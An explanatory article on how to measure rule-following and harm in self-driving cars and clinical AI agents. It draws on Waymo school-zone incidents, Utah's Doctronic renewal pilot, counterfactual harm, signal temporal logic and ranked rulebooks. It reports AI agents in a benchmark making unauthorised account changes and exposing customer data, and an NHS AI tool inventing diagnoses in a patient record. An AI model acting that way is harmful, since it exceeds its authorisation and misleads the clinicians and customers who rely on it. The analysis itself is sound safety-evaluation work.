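# Constraint adherence and harm prevention as safety measures for self-driving vehicles and clinical AI agents

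## What are the two measures, and why report both?

An AI system that drives a car or takes part in a patient's care can injure people when it makes mistakes. Constraint adherence is how reliably the system follows rules fixed in advance, such as stopping for a school bus or never prescribing a controlled drug. Harm prevention is how much injury the system causes and how much it averts. The two measures tend to agree, because most traffic and prescribing rules exist to prevent injuries. They differ when a system breaks a rule without hurting anyone, or when someone is hurt even though the system followed every rule.

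### Broken rules without injury, and injury without a broken rule

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. A driverless Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and stopped, as Texas law requires. According to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though no crash occurred.

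*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a clinical case in which a London patient was invited to a diabetes screening although he did not have diabetes. Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had produced a summary for his medical record that falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease and included a fake hospital address. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, according to an account shared by Patient Safety Learning, a British charity. A health service representative said that the practice used AI in a limited, supervised way and attributed the mistake to a one-off human error. The summary broke the basic rule that an entry in a patient's record must describe that patient. This led only to a needless invitation, but a doctor who later relied on the false heart diagnosis could have done him real harm.

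The opposite case occurred in Miami Beach, Florida, in July 2026. A Waymo car had slowed to a stop when another car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into the front of the Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. These details come from Waymo's own crash report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, and nothing in them suggests that the Waymo car broke a rule.

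A crash in Santa Monica, California, is a less tidy example because the Waymo car itself struck someone. On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed the street quickly between stopped vehicles. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, braked, and hit her. She reported minor injuries. The crash site was about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, or roughly 1.6 seconds at 17 mph, so the car's speed at the end of that zone also matters. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). NHTSA is examining whether the car kept to speed limits, but its main concern is whether the car showed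 "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. A car can be under the limit and still be too fast for a street full of children. Neither agency has so far established a violation.

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions under a pilot agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the system to renew, for 30, 60 or 90 days, a medicine that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The system may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. In a hypothetical case, a woman asks for a renewal of her levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, and the system renews it within these limits. A blood test at another clinic a month earlier had shown that her dose had become too high. She keeps taking it and develops an irregular heartbeat.

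The woman is fictional, but the gap behind her case may well exist. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) notes that levothyroxine is on Doctronic's list and needs blood tests for safe use. It also cites researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no evidence in the public materials that the system has access to laboratory results. They point out that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

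### The basic terms

A constraint is a rule fixed in advance that limits what a system may do or requires it to act. A violation is a failure to keep a constraint that applied, whether or not anyone was hurt. Since some constraints require action, a system can violate them by doing nothing. Clinicians call failing to do what the situation needed an error of omission, and doing what one should not have done an error of commission. Driving past the bus was an error of commission. The levothyroxine patient was harmed by an omission, since nobody looked at her blood test, but none of the limits listed above required anyone to look.

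The constraints on a system depend on the conditions for which it is approved. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, meaning that it needs no human driver but works only in certain areas or circumstances. A clinical agent is an AI system that advises on, orders or carries out steps in a patient's care, and its constraints likewise depend on its approved use. Doctronic's approved use covers prescription renewals. A hospital could learn very little from a good record on renewals about how the same software would handle a new prescription.

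The adherence rate is the share of tasks, trips or opportunities without a violation. Interpreting it requires knowing the denominator, called exposure, which may be counted in miles, encounters or decisions. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars near its buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), but calculating a rate would also require the number of stopped buses that the cars met. Utah's figures show how much the choice of denominator can matter. Nonalgorithmic reports 2,317 renewal requests from January through September 2026, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. That is 0.56% of all requests, but it would be more than 2% of the reviewed renewals if physicians reviewed only those that the AI completed.

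Harm is injury or loss to a person, judged against a stated alternative such as no action or what a human would have done. Severity is how bad a harm is on a stated scale. Judging whether a system's rate is good or bad also requires a human benchmark, the rate at which human drivers or clinicians have the same kind of event under matched conditions. In Austin, five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. A single incident is not a benchmark, but it shows why a count of the Waymo fleet's violations is not enough to tell whether the fleet is worse than the drivers around it.

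Safety engineers also separate lagging indicators, which count injuries and crashes after they happen, from leading indicators, which are warning signs. NHTSA's investigation summaries list the two on separate lines. In October 2026 the agency opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The file lists four incidents, no crashes and no injuries. These are still allegations, and the agency has not decided whether to grant the petition. A surrogate measure is a frequent warning sign, such as hard braking, used in place of a harm that is too rare to count quickly. It is useful only to the extent that it tracks that harm.

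Regulators do act on warning signs alone. Waymo's December 2025 recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo had already updated the software on all affected vehicles when it filed. The January 12 incident in Austin happened about two months after that update. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the recorded incidents happened after it.

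Utah designed its pilot to record warning signs. In the opening phase, according to a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), a licensed physician reviews and approves every AI renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, and any disagreement between the physician and the AI gets a risk score. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that the reported disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Because a physician checks each renewal, an AI error can be counted without reaching a patient, so the absence of incidents in that phase is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Human involvement can also introduce errors, as in Austin, where the car had stopped correctly and moved off after a human gave it a wrong answer. Any published rate should make clear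 whether it describes the software alone or the software with its human helpers.

Developers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case needs numbers with fixed meanings.

### A formula for each measure

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a compact pair of definitions. Their subject is AI agents in general, meaning programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves. An evaluator first writes down a set of constraints. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another system broke a rule or caused harm, then reads the record of each task and lists the violations. Each violation gets a severity weight: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1.0 for high. A task with several violations takes the weight of the worst one. Then:

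compliance = tasks without a violation ÷ all tasks

harm score = 1 − mean severity weight among the tasks with a violation

combined safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity given violation]

Here P(violation) is the share of tasks with a violation, or 1 minus compliance, and E[severity given violation] is the mean severity among those tasks, or 1 minus the harm score. Multiplying the two follows a classical definition of risk, which Rabanser and colleagues take from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). Higher is better for all three scores, including the harm score. Because the mildest violation has a severity weight of 0.25, an agent with any violations cannot have a harm score above 0.75.

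The severity in these formulas is a grade that the judge assigns to a violation, and it need not correspond to an actual injury. A judge could grade the Austin incident low because no one was hurt, or high because children were boarding, and the formula works with either grade. Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on LLM judging as a limitation of their work.

The team applied the scores to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The detailed safety results come from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change airline bookings, process cancellations and issue refunds. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. The four constraints were to make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to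 get around policy.

The most recent models violated these constraints markedly less often than older ones. Most of their violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind for every model. High-severity violations, such as exposing a customer's data, became rare but still occurred. The trend is encouraging, but the test was narrow, since none of these agents drove a car or treated a patient. The scoring method carries over to those settings more than the scores do.

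The same paper also computes an overall reliability score that excludes safety. It averages consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success) and robustness (whether it copes with faults and rephrased instructions). Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because violations are a "tail phenomenon", where the rare disaster is what matters and an average hides it. Suppose an agent scores 0.70 on each of the other three dimensions and commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks. Its combined safety is 0.99, so including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.70 to about 0.77 despite those violations. Rabanser and colleagues propose treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint, to be examined separately. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a target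 for catastrophic errors alone, of one per billion flight hours.

### Two agents with the same score

The objection to averaging also applies to the combined safety score, which is an average over tasks. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 tasks, with at most one violation per task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-severity violations | 30 | 0 |
| Medium-severity violations | 8 | 1 |
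| High-severity violations | 2 | 13 |
| Tasks with a violation | 40 | 14 |
| Compliance | 0.960 | 0.986 |
| Mean severity when violating | 0.3375 | 0.9643 |
| Harm score | 0.6625 | 0.0357 |
| Combined safety | 0.9865 | 0.9865 |

Agent A's weights add up to 30 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.0 = 13.5, and Agent B's to 1 × 0.5 + 13 × 1.0 = 13.5. Dividing by 1,000 tasks gives 0.0135 for each, so both agents score 0.9865, but B has 13 severe events and A has 2. If "severe" means a drug error that puts a patient in intensive care, no hospital would regard the two as interchangeable. Using compliance alone would be worse, because it ranks B ahead of A.

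The agents tie because the weights count one severe violation as four mild ones. If the weight of a severe violation is raised from 1 to 5, A's total becomes 21.5 and B's becomes 65.5, even though neither agent's behaviour has changed. Choosing the weights means judging how many small wrongs equal a large one, and people who disagree on that number can still compare the agents using the row of severe violations.

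Reported alone, the harm score can fall even when an agent becomes safer. If A's developers eliminated all 30 low-severity violations and changed nothing else, the agent would be safer, but its harm score would fall from 0.6625 to 0.40 because the remaining violations would be worse on average. Compliance would rise from 0.96 to 0.99 and explain the drop, which is a good practical reason to report both measures. Even together, the two measures don't always show how many violations were severe. Thirty medium violations give the same compliance and harm score as 20 low and 10 high ones. To know how many severe events there were, a reader needs the counts at each level of severity, along with the number of tasks.

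Some harms also don't appear in any of these figures. The harm score is a mean over tasks with a violation, so it leaves out injuries that occur without one. On the facts in Waymo's report, the Miami Beach collision would be recorded as a fully compliant trip. The levothyroxine renewal would count as a success despite the irregular heartbeat. An evaluator could later add a constraint, such as requiring the system to check a recent blood test before renewing a thyroid medicine, so that the next such case would register. But this only helps with harms that somebody has already thought of. To find the others, someone has to start from the people who were hurt and work back to what the system did.

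## What counts as harm, and compared with what?

Attributing an injury to a system requires asking what would have happened otherwise. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the definition of harm that philosophers most widely accept, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

"Without the action" is vague, since a doctor who had not prescribed one drug might have prescribed another, or none. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) therefore compares an action with a stated default, or baseline. The natural baseline is a placebo for a new drug and standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision.

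### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate, but it cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
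| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Benefit minus harm | 30 | 30 |

Treatment 2 kills 20 patients. If the drug is equally dangerous to patients who would have recovered without treatment and those who would not, half of those 20 would have lived if left untreated. The same number of patients survive under both treatments, so counting only survivors would not show this difference.

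The general formula gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person concerned:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the baseline − actual utility)

benefit = expected value of max(0, actual utility − utility under the baseline)

The "max(0, …)" stops one patient's rescue from cancelling another's death. Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average utility between the action and the baseline. An ordinary comparison of survival rates measures only that difference, which is 30 patients per 100 for both treatments.

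According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1. A patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer it, because her chance of survival is 80% with either treatment. The preference depends on the view that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Anyone who holds that view can subtract from the utility a penalty equal to the harm multiplied by λ, where the size of λ is an ethical choice. The treatments score equally when λ is 0, and treatment 1 scores higher when λ is above 0.

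In a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day, with a dose of zero as the baseline for harm. A dose that reduced the average improvement in symptoms by 2% could cut the harm by 90%.

The team also proved a more general result about AI systems with goals that depend only on outcomes. Under mild conditions, there is always some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes the system's best policy needlessly harmful, even if it retrains. A policy is needlessly harmful if another option would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. The proof does not show how often a hospital would encounter such a change.

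### Hard cases

Suppose Alice decides not to give her friend Bob a set of golf clubs. Few people would say she harmed him, even though he would have been happier with them. But if Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she does harm him by keeping them. Richens and colleagues explain the difference by comparing Alice's choice with a baseline of what she owes Bob, which is nothing if she is his friend and the clubs if she is the clerk.

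In medicine it is often less clear what a patient is owed. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than humans overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. His family compares this with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy. The levothyroxine patient's case also depends on the comparison. The AI renewal harmed her compared with a physician who checks her blood test, but made no difference compared with one who renews the prescription without looking.

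A simple comparison also fails when the harm would have happened anyway. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a refugee camp, mistaking it for the camp of a rebel group that was about to kill all the refugees. If the drone had not fired, the rebels would have killed the refugees, so the comparison gives a harm of zero, yet almost anyone would say that the drone harmed them. The solution is to hold part of what actually happened fixed, in this case the fact that the rebels never attacked. The refugees then live if the drone does not fire. Richens and colleagues use a similar method, which separates the direct effect of an action from its effect through other people's behaviour.

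This method gives an odd answer when an action is meant to prevent something worse. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert Bob, the driver, but he would need 10 seconds to react and the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Had it done nothing, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. Compared with doing nothing, the car helped Bob. But if one holds fixed that the two cars never collided, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the car harmed him. An analyst therefore has to choose which effects to include as well as which baseline to use. For a safety statistic, the total effect is the better choice because the aim is to find out whether people end up better or worse off.

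Bob proposes his own baseline. He claims that, if alerted, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane, passed the stationary car and pulled back in unhurt. That might have been better for him, but it would have put the oncoming drivers at risk.

Harm can also shift between groups without showing in the totals. If robotaxis replaced some of a city's human-driven cars, injuries to car occupants might fall from 30 a year to 18 while injuries to cyclists rose from 10 to 14. The total would fall from 40 to 32, but at least four of the remaining injuries would not have happened without the change. The formula above is for one person, so applying it to a city means calculating harm and benefit for each resident before adding them up. Nobody can do that exactly, but a developer can at least publish separate figures for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists.

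Risk without injury needs different treatment. The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin did no harm, unless fright counts, but the expected harm before the pass was above zero. If such a pass injured a child once in 100,000 times (an invented figure), the expected number of injuries from the 19 violations the school district documented would be 0.00019. An honest report could include the 19 violations, the absence of injuries and the small expected harm. Expected harm is the hardest of these to obtain, because somebody has to estimate the chance of injury.

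### Objections to the account

The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. One reason for such doubts is that whether an event counts as harm can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Beckers and colleagues accept this and define an event as harmful when it causes an outcome worse than a default level of utility, which people may disagree about. They regard this as a strength because it shows where a dispute lies. For example, two people may agree on every fact about a doctor euthanizing a suffering patient, but disagree about whether the doctor harms the patient only because they use different defaults.

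That reply is fair as philosophy, but in practice a company that chooses its baseline after a crash can choose one that makes its product look good, and a critic can choose one that makes it look bad. Fixing the baseline in advance would help, and so would reporting the result against more than one baseline.

Another objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, or to an untreated patient with it. A randomised trial of either treatment in the example would find 50% survival without it and 80% with it. The treatment could therefore have killed anywhere from 0 to 20 of every 100 patients, depending on how many of those who died under treatment would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues agree that data alone cannot determine the number. They rely on a causal model, which describes how each action produces its outcomes, and they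 also give a way to calculate an upper limit on harm when the model is unknown. In this example the limit is 20 per 100, which is too high to reassure many patients. Evidence about how patients died could narrow the range, such as post-mortem examinations showing whether the drug or the disease killed each one.

In a road crash, we can use physics to predict well how a car slows once its brakes are on, but it is much harder to predict what a human driver would have done before braking.

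### The Santa Monica collision

Shortly before it struck the nine-year-old, the Waymo car had dropped off a passenger in front of her school and turned the corner, according to the NTSB. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so if the model is right, the car's quick braking made the energy of the impact more than four-fifths lower than it would have been with that driver.

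The result depends on what "the same situation" includes. Waymo's post does not name the driver model, but Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, links the claim to NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, describes the model. The standard is demanding in one respect, because the modelled driver is always attentive and no real driver is. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the difficulty of meeting the standard depends on the response time Waymo selects.

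The standard is lenient in another respect. The modelled driver does everything the Waymo car did until the conflict begins, including driving at the same speed. Scanlon and colleagues say they chose this because they wanted to measure only the emergency response. They class precautions such as "managing occlusions" (dealing with places where something blocks the view) as a separate skill that the comparison leaves out. If Waymo used NIEON for Santa Monica, the modelled driver also passed the queue of stopped cars at 17 mph.

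Over a fixed distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. With speeds in mph, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo, enough to stop a car approaching at 15.9 mph. For the modelled human, who brakes later, it was 17² − 14² = 93, enough to stop a car approaching at 9.6 mph. The true thresholds would be somewhat higher, because a slower car covers less road before the brakes take hold. So a human who had slowed to 9 mph would probably have stopped short of the girl despite slower reactions. A Waymo travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, would probably have stopped too. These estimates use rounded speeds and assume that the car was at the same spot when she appeared, and they cannot replace a crash reconstruction.

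Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who responds to visible risks before an emergency. NHTSA's notice lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman writes that a child appearing from between cars is an ordinary event at school dropoff. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that old drivers have much better safety records than young ones, despite slower reflexes. He also suggested that a careful driver might have taken another route.

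This is a strong objection to Waymo's claim of a "material safety benefit", because the company showed a benefit only in the last moments before impact. But it does not prove that the car drove carelessly, because the car was already 8 mph under the limit at the crash site and Koopman gives no measurements of how fast careful drivers pass that school at drop-off time. Those measurements would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about reaction times.

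Some local parents use a third baseline, the drivers they actually see. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets said that distracted and speeding humans are the most persistent threat to children, and argued that more Waymo cars, together with better street design, would make the streets safer. She could be right about the fleet even if Koopman is right about this crash, because her claim depends on crash rates over many miles, while his is about what one car should have done.

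Waymo and researchers at TU Delft have since developed a model that could address part of Koopman's criticism. Waymo (2026) introduced it in June 2026 as ReD, short for Reference Driver, and says it can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. The announcement gives no ReD result for Santa Monica.

Outsiders have little evidence for checking any of these comparisons. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should share its video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged. NHTSA has asked the company for footage of the 30 seconds before contact and for any simulations or analyses of the crash, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

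## When has a self-driving car broken a rule?

To decide whether the Waymo car in Santa Monica was speeding before the crash, an investigator has to establish whether the 15-mph limit applied on that street at that hour, decide what counts as exceeding it, and compare it with the car's speeds up to the end of the zone. This should still be easier than settling how much harm the car did, because a speed limit is a number. Checking millions of miles by computer takes the same steps: finding the rule that applies, turning it into a precise condition on the car's movements over time, and testing a recording of the drive against that condition.

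### Finding the rule that applies

A manoeuvre that is legal on one street can be illegal on the next. Whether a left turn is legal may depend on the signal, the signs, the road markings and the right of way, and the rules differ between cities and change over time. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could match laws to scenes. The researchers split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each describing one situation, and drew up 227 tags for features of a scene, such as a T-intersection or a crosswalk. For each provision and each tag, the model had to give a yes-or-no answer on whether the provision described a scene with that feature.

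Without tuning, the model found about 96% of the correct tags (its recall), but only 19% of the tags it assigned were correct (its precision). When a provision mentioned only traffic lights, the model often added tags for intersections and crosswalks, probably because the three tend to occur together on real roads. The team then gave the model a short learned prompt for each tag, tuned on labelled examples, and left the model itself unchanged. Precision rose to 76%, and recall barely changed, at about 95%. Conventional fine-tuning, which adjusts the model, reached a precision of 87% but missed most of the correct tags.

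These errors matter because Jian and colleagues' system retrieves a provision only if the scene has every feature tagged on that provision. If a rule about traffic lights wrongly has the crosswalk tag, the system will miss it at any signal without a crosswalk. A missing tag makes the system retrieve a rule where it does not apply. Because about a quarter of the tags are still wrong, a lawyer would need to check the tags before anyone relied on them, though this is manageable for 310 provisions.

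The same model did well on questions from the Chinese driving-licence exam but much worse when it had to work out what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of scene features. The team scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with answers written by hand. Unaided, the model scored 0.23 on required actions and 0.15 on prohibited ones, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 with the full method. Word overlap is a crude test of legal accuracy, since "may overtake" and "may not overtake" share most of their words. All of these results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, so they are weak evidence of how the much larger models of late 2026 would do.

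### Turning the rule into a formula

Most researchers who encode traffic rules for computers use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this work, which includes versions of German motorway and intersection rules. Encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work that researchers often start with a small part of it.

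Signal temporal logic is a version that works with measured quantities such as speed and distance. Its two most useful operators are "always", written G for globally, and "eventually", written F for finally. A speed limit of 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) becomes:

G (speed < 13.4)

A formula like this shows whether the car kept the rule. It also gives a number called robustness, which measures how far the car was from breaking the rule or how badly it broke it. Suppose a car's recorded speeds are 12.9, 13.2 and 14.0 m/s. Subtracting each from the 13.4 m/s limit leaves margins of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.6. For an "always" rule, the robustness is the smallest margin, here −0.6. The negative sign means that the car broke the rule, and the size means that it was only 0.6 m/s (about 1.3 mph) too fast at its worst moment.

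For an "eventually" rule, the robustness is the largest margin, because the car has to meet the condition only once. For example, a stop-sign rule might count a car as stopped when its speed is at most 0.1 m/s, so the margin is 0.1 minus the speed. If the car approaches the line at 4.0, 1.5 and 0.6 m/s and then speeds up to 2.0, the margins are −3.9, −1.4, −0.5 and −1.9. The robustness is −0.5, which means the car never stopped and its lowest speed was 0.5 m/s too high. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to combine such conditions. In the standard version, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

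These operators are enough to write conditional rules, such as "if a stopped school bus has its signals on, the car must stay still". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car that never encounters a school bus satisfies the rule on every trip. The adherence rate for this rule should therefore be the share of encounters with stopped, signaling buses in which the car stayed still, not the share of all trips on which the rule was satisfied.

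A checker also has to determine correctly whether the "if" part of a rule was met. In Austin, a checker that relied on the human assistant's wrong answer would have found no violation. It would have needed a separate source, such as the bus's own record of when its lights were on, to catch the mistake.

Robustness is limited too, because it records only the worst moment. A car that is 0.6 m/s over the limit for a tenth of a second gets the same −0.6 as one that is 0.6 m/s over for ten minutes. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing. For a speed limit, a simple alternative is to report the top speed and the number of seconds over the limit.

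### How assumptions decide what counts as a violation

A speed limit specifies a number, but many rules do not. Manas and colleagues cite a law that requires a "sufficient" distance between vehicles. Somebody has to choose that distance before a computer can check the rule.

One approach is to work out how much room a driver needs to avoid hitting the car in front if it brakes hard. The answer follows from school mechanics. Let both cars travel at speed v. The rear car takes a response time t to react and, in the worst case, is still accelerating at rate a during that time. It then brakes at rate b, while the front car brakes at rate c. The smallest safe gap is:

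gap = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² ÷ 2b − v² ÷ 2c

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration is 3 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², the gap must be 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. The table applies other braking assumptions to a car that follows 30 metres behind another.

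| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Smallest safe gap | Is 30 metres a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | Yes |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 35 m | Yes |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m | No |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m | No |

The car drives the same way in every row. A developer that assumes strong brakes for its own car can report far fewer violations than a competitor whose car drives identically but who assumes weaker brakes. The assumption may be fair, since a car with good brakes can follow more closely, but it should also hold on wet roads and with worn tyres. A published violation rate for following distance means little unless the assumed braking values are published with it.

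### When rules conflict

Sometimes a car cannot follow every rule. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a scooter rider who suddenly fell from a bike lane into the path of a Waymo car. The car swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. It could not avoid the rider without leaving its lane, and hardly anyone would want it to have stayed there. The paper also describes a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A checker that only counts lane departures would treat the two cars alike.

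Writing an exception for every possible conflict between rules is impractical, so engineers rank the rules instead. They call a ranked set a rulebook. When a car cannot follow every rule, it should break the least important ones, and as little as possible. This approach is called minimum-violation planning.

Halder and colleagues illustrate ranked rules with a broken-down car that blocks a lane. The automated car behind it compares possible paths on the highest-ranked rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. A path that hits something ranks last, however well it does on the other rules. The path that makes the most progress is also rejected, because it never returns to the lane. The best-ranked path leaves the lane, passes the broken-down car and returns.

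Comparing paths this way can take a lot of computing, so Halder and colleagues give each path a single score. They round each violation to one of a limited set of levels and use the levels as the digits of a number, with the most important rule first. For example, with levels from 0 to 9 and three rules, a path with violations of 0, 2 and 7 scores 027 and a path with 0, 5 and 0 scores 050. The first path is better because it violates the second rule less, even though it violates the third rule more. Rounding also makes a trivial difference on an important rule count as a tie.

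ScenicRules, a benchmark for testing driving software in simulation, uses a similar idea to grade a whole drive. Its 19 rules range from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to passenger comfort. Each rule has a weight of 2 raised to the number of rules ranked below it. In a strict ranking of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together, which adds up to 7. Each rule counts only once per drive, so crossing a lane line forty times scores no worse than crossing it once. This also prevents violations of lower-ranked rules from adding up to a violation of a higher-ranked one, whereas four mild violations were as bad as one severe one under the severity weights from the customer-service study.

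Nineteen rules can be ranked in more than 10³⁵ ways, so Chang and colleagues sorted them into groups and ranked the groups. Rules that directly affect people's safety come first, followed by rules about staying in the correct part of the road. Progress and comfort come last, so the Tesla's detour around the puddle would be a mistake under this ranking.

This ranking was tested against human judgment on an existing set of 92 traffic scenes in which people had compared pairs of possible paths. The rulebook's choice matched people's preference about 81% of the time. That is close to the practical ceiling, because the typical judge agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time.

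In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car. Under the rulebook, the car should change lanes to give them more room, but most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. People seem to care about who created a conflict as well as which rule the car broke, and a list of distances and speeds doesn't include who created it.

Whether a car has broken a rule also depends on the rule's wording. The standard version of the rule about staying on the correct side of the road covers the car's whole body. Chang and colleagues also tested a version that checks only the car's centre point, and neither version is obviously a misreading of the law. With the centre-point version, the rulebook ranked 69 pairs of paths differently, and its agreement with people fell from 81% to 79%.

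Rankings are especially useful when nearly every drive breaks some rule. Chang and colleagues tested two simple driving programs in near-accident scenes rebuilt from California crash reports, searching for conditions in which the programs would fail. In the scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, the first program broke at least one rule in 99% of runs and the second in 97%, so they did almost equally badly by that measure. Their weighted scores differed more, averaging 0.47 for the first and 0.25 for the second on a scale from 0 (no rules broken) to 1 (all rules broken).

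The law often leaves the ranking of rules incomplete. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from shipping. A vessel must hold its course while another overtakes it, but must turn to give way to one crossing its path. If both situations arise at once, it cannot fulfil both duties. The international rules put avoiding a collision first, but do not rank the other two duties.

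Their solution is to leave such rules unranked and examine each violation afterwards. In seven simulated encounters with up to four vessels, they showed that every violation was either forced by another rule of higher or unranked priority, or impossible to avoid with the manoeuvres available. The same distinction would be useful on the road. Waymo's swerve around the scooter rider would still count as a lane violation, but a report could list it as forced, separately from avoidable ones.

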